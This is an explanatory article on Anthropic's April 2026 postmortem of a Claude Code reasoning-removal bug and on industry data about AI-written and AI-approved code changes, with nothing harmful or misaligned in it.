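After weeks of complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic published a postmortem on 23 April 2026. The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes. One of them, released on 26 March, had a bug that a code review could have caught.

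The change concerned Claude's reasoning, the notes it writes while working through a task. A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code sends it the conversation so far each time, including this reasoning, which lets Claude see why it made earlier edits. Processing a long conversation takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic temporarily caches the result. If the user leaves the session for more than an hour, the cached result is gone and the model has to process the whole conversation again.

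Long conversations can make this a problem for users. Cherny gave the extreme example of a conversation of 900,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). After an hour's break, the next message could use up a significant part of the customer's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

Anthropic therefore wanted Claude Code to remove old reasoning once when somebody returned after more than an hour, then keep all new reasoning as usual. But the code never switched the removal off. After one such break, every request for the rest of the session made the model's servers keep only the latest block of reasoning.

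Suppose the theatre's engineer comes back from a long lunch and asks Claude to finish the group bookings. Claude works out that seats must stay held until the teacher pays, and changes the code to do this. A few requests later, it can still see the change but not the reason for it, so it might decide that holding seats for so long is a mistake and change the code back. If the engineer sent another message while Claude was using a tool, Claude could lose even its reasoning from the work in progress.

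Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and used its tools strangely. The bug probably also made sessions use more computation, because every time Claude Code dropped more reasoning, the conversation no longer matched the cached version and the model had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reported reaching their usage limits too quickly.

### Why nobody caught it

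According to the postmortem, several people and automated reviewers checked the change and missed the bug. Tests of single functions and of the whole program missed it too, as did automated verification and Anthropic's staff when they used the program themselves. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it involved three systems at once: the way Claude Code manages a conversation, the interface through which it reaches the model, and the model's reasoning feature.

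A test can catch a bug like this only if it continues past the first request after the idle period. A test that leaves a session idle for an hour, sends one message and checks that the old reasoning is gone will pass whether or not the bug is there. The two versions differ only from the next request onwards, when the correct code keeps the new reasoning and the faulty code discards it. Anthropic doesn't say what its tests checked, but those later requests are easy to leave out of a test meant to confirm that the removal works.

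Staff didn't find the bug through their own use, partly because of two unrelated experiments. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages, and only staff had it. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when testing the version customers had.

After the bug was released, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the faulty change. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

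One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses, according to InfoQ. She found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she described fit the three causes Anthropic gave. Anthropic said users helped it find the faults by sending feedback or posting examples it could reproduce.

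The bug is evidence about the checks, which all missed it. As with several copies of one reviewer, extra checks help little if they all leave the same case untested, such as continuing a session after an hour's break. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or a person wrote the faulty change, or how many lines it had, so the bug isn't evidence that Claude's code is worse than people's or that long changes are riskier.

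The case also shows the weakness of revert rates. Anthropic writes that it reverted the other two changes but "fixed" this one. If engineers repaired the code with a new change, the revert count would not include this case, even though customers had trouble for two weeks.

### Would a newer Claude have found it?

During the investigation, Anthropic ran its Code Review tool on the pull requests behind the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the repositories needed for full context, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, three weeks after the faulty change.

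This suggests that better models will catch some bugs that older ones miss, even if the review process doesn't change. It also shows why a reviewer may need to see more than the pull request's own repository. Someone who saw only Claude Code's repository might not know exactly what the other system would do with the request to remove reasoning. After the test, Anthropic began adding support for extra repositories to Code Review.

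However, the test covers one bug, and Anthropic knew where it was. That made choosing the right repositories much easier than for a new change that might affect any of dozens of systems. Anthropic doesn't report how often each model would find the bug in repeated attempts, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found it without the extra code. In Airbnb's security tests, Opus 4.7 missed most of the known flaws in pull requests.

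The other two faults were failures in testing how well the model performs. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter waits. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but Claude later scored 3% lower on one of a broader set of evaluations, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

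A search for bugs would probably have passed both changes, since the software worked as intended. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every model when it changes Claude's standing instructions, and to test what each line does. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make Claude less capable, and says more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers have.

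Few failures are explained in this much detail. On 16 February, errors affected claude.ai, Claude Code and the service that other companies' programs use to reach Claude. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) records that engineers identified the problem within about half an hour of the first notice and declared it resolved after about three hours, but it gives no cause. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) describes a two-hour disruption that the official notice also didn't explain. Either could have come from a faulty code change, a broken machine or too many users, so neither is evidence for or against the way Anthropic reviews code.

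### More incidents at companies that use AI heavily

Data from other companies are mixed. The most worrying come from Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over two years. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits if managers think they have a problem that needs measuring.

For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI tools least with the two quarters when they used them most. Monthly incidents, which include outages, security events and other failures that customers notice, rose by 58%. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and bugs per pull request by 29%. Faros also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 243%, which it says makes each merged change more than three times as likely to cause an incident.

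That last figure doesn't fit the others. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and incidents per pull request by 243%, the teams must have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, but Faros reports that the number merged per developer rose by 16%. With that increase and a stable number of developers, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%. The figures may come from different groups of companies, since Faros included any measure for which at least six companies had data. The bug figures are more consistent. If bugs per developer rose by 54% and pull requests per developer by 16%, bugs per pull request would have risen by about 33%, close to the 29% that Faros reports.

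The average pull request also grew 51% longer, and Faros hasn't yet adjusted its results for this. If bugs rose 29% while lines of code rose 51%, there were about 15% fewer bugs per line. This rough calculation from averages suggests that AI may have led to more bugs mainly because the teams produced more code. Customers are still affected by the total number of bugs.

The comparison can't show that AI caused the increase, because other things changed at these companies over the two years. It also provides little evidence about agents that work alone, which opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. Anthropic's engineers had far more automation by then, and probably better tests, though Faros found that teams with strong engineering practices saw the same decline as other teams.

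### Companies that let AI approve changes

Companies that let AI approve some changes without a person report better results. Intercom, which makes customer service software, approves more than 19% of its pull requests this way. According to its article *AI is approving our pull requests*, none of the more than 100 such changes in a pilot were reverted. In the first four weeks of the wider release, another 497 changes written by Claude went live without a person's approval.

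Intercom also compares the revert rates of code written by AI and by people. For server code, the rates were 0.53% for AI and 5.39% for people. For the user interface, they were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare authors, so they don't show whether AI or people review code better. Even as a comparison of authors, they may be unfair, because agents drive more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests and the few changes people still write could be unusually difficult or urgent.

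Downtime is a more useful measure because customers experience it directly. Intercom says downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, so downtime per release fell to about a third of its previous level. Intercom was changing much else in those nine months, so AI approval can't be credited with all of the improvement. The company also points out that people had approved every past product change that caused an outage. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people also approved the changes that caused no trouble.

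Vercel, a company that hosts websites, made a closer comparison between changes with and without human review. A language model sorted pull requests by risk, and some low-risk ones skipped human review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports no reverts among 671 of these changes and two among 513 low-risk changes that people still reviewed. Release rollbacks also fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and none of those during the experiment was due to a change that had skipped review.

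The difference between zero and two reverts is too small to show that skipping review is safer. If the unreviewed changes had the same true revert rate as the others, Vercel would have expected about 2.6 reverts and would have had a 7% chance of seeing none. But the result makes it unlikely that review was preventing many reverts in this group.

At Customer.io, whose software sends messages to other companies' customers, AI approved 500 pull requests without a production incident, according to Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. A result of zero always leaves some doubt, and the table applies Vercel's statistical method to all three companies to show how much:

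| Company | Changes without human approval | Reported failures | Highest true rate that fits the result |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Intercom (pilot) | Over 100 | No reverts | Just under 4% |
| Customer.io | 500 | No incidents | 0.8% |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | 0.6% |

If Anthropic had reverted even 0.6% of the 2,500 changes it merged into its monorepo each day in May, it would have had 15 reverts a day.

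These successes also depend on which changes the companies allow through. Intercom's agent refuses to approve large pull requests and asks the engineer to split them, so it probably wouldn't approve most changes of the length Krieger described. Vercel always treats a pull request as high risk if it touches 100 or more files, and requires a person to review changes to any code that has a code owner. A 2,500-line change might touch only 30 files, and then the language model would have to judge its risk.
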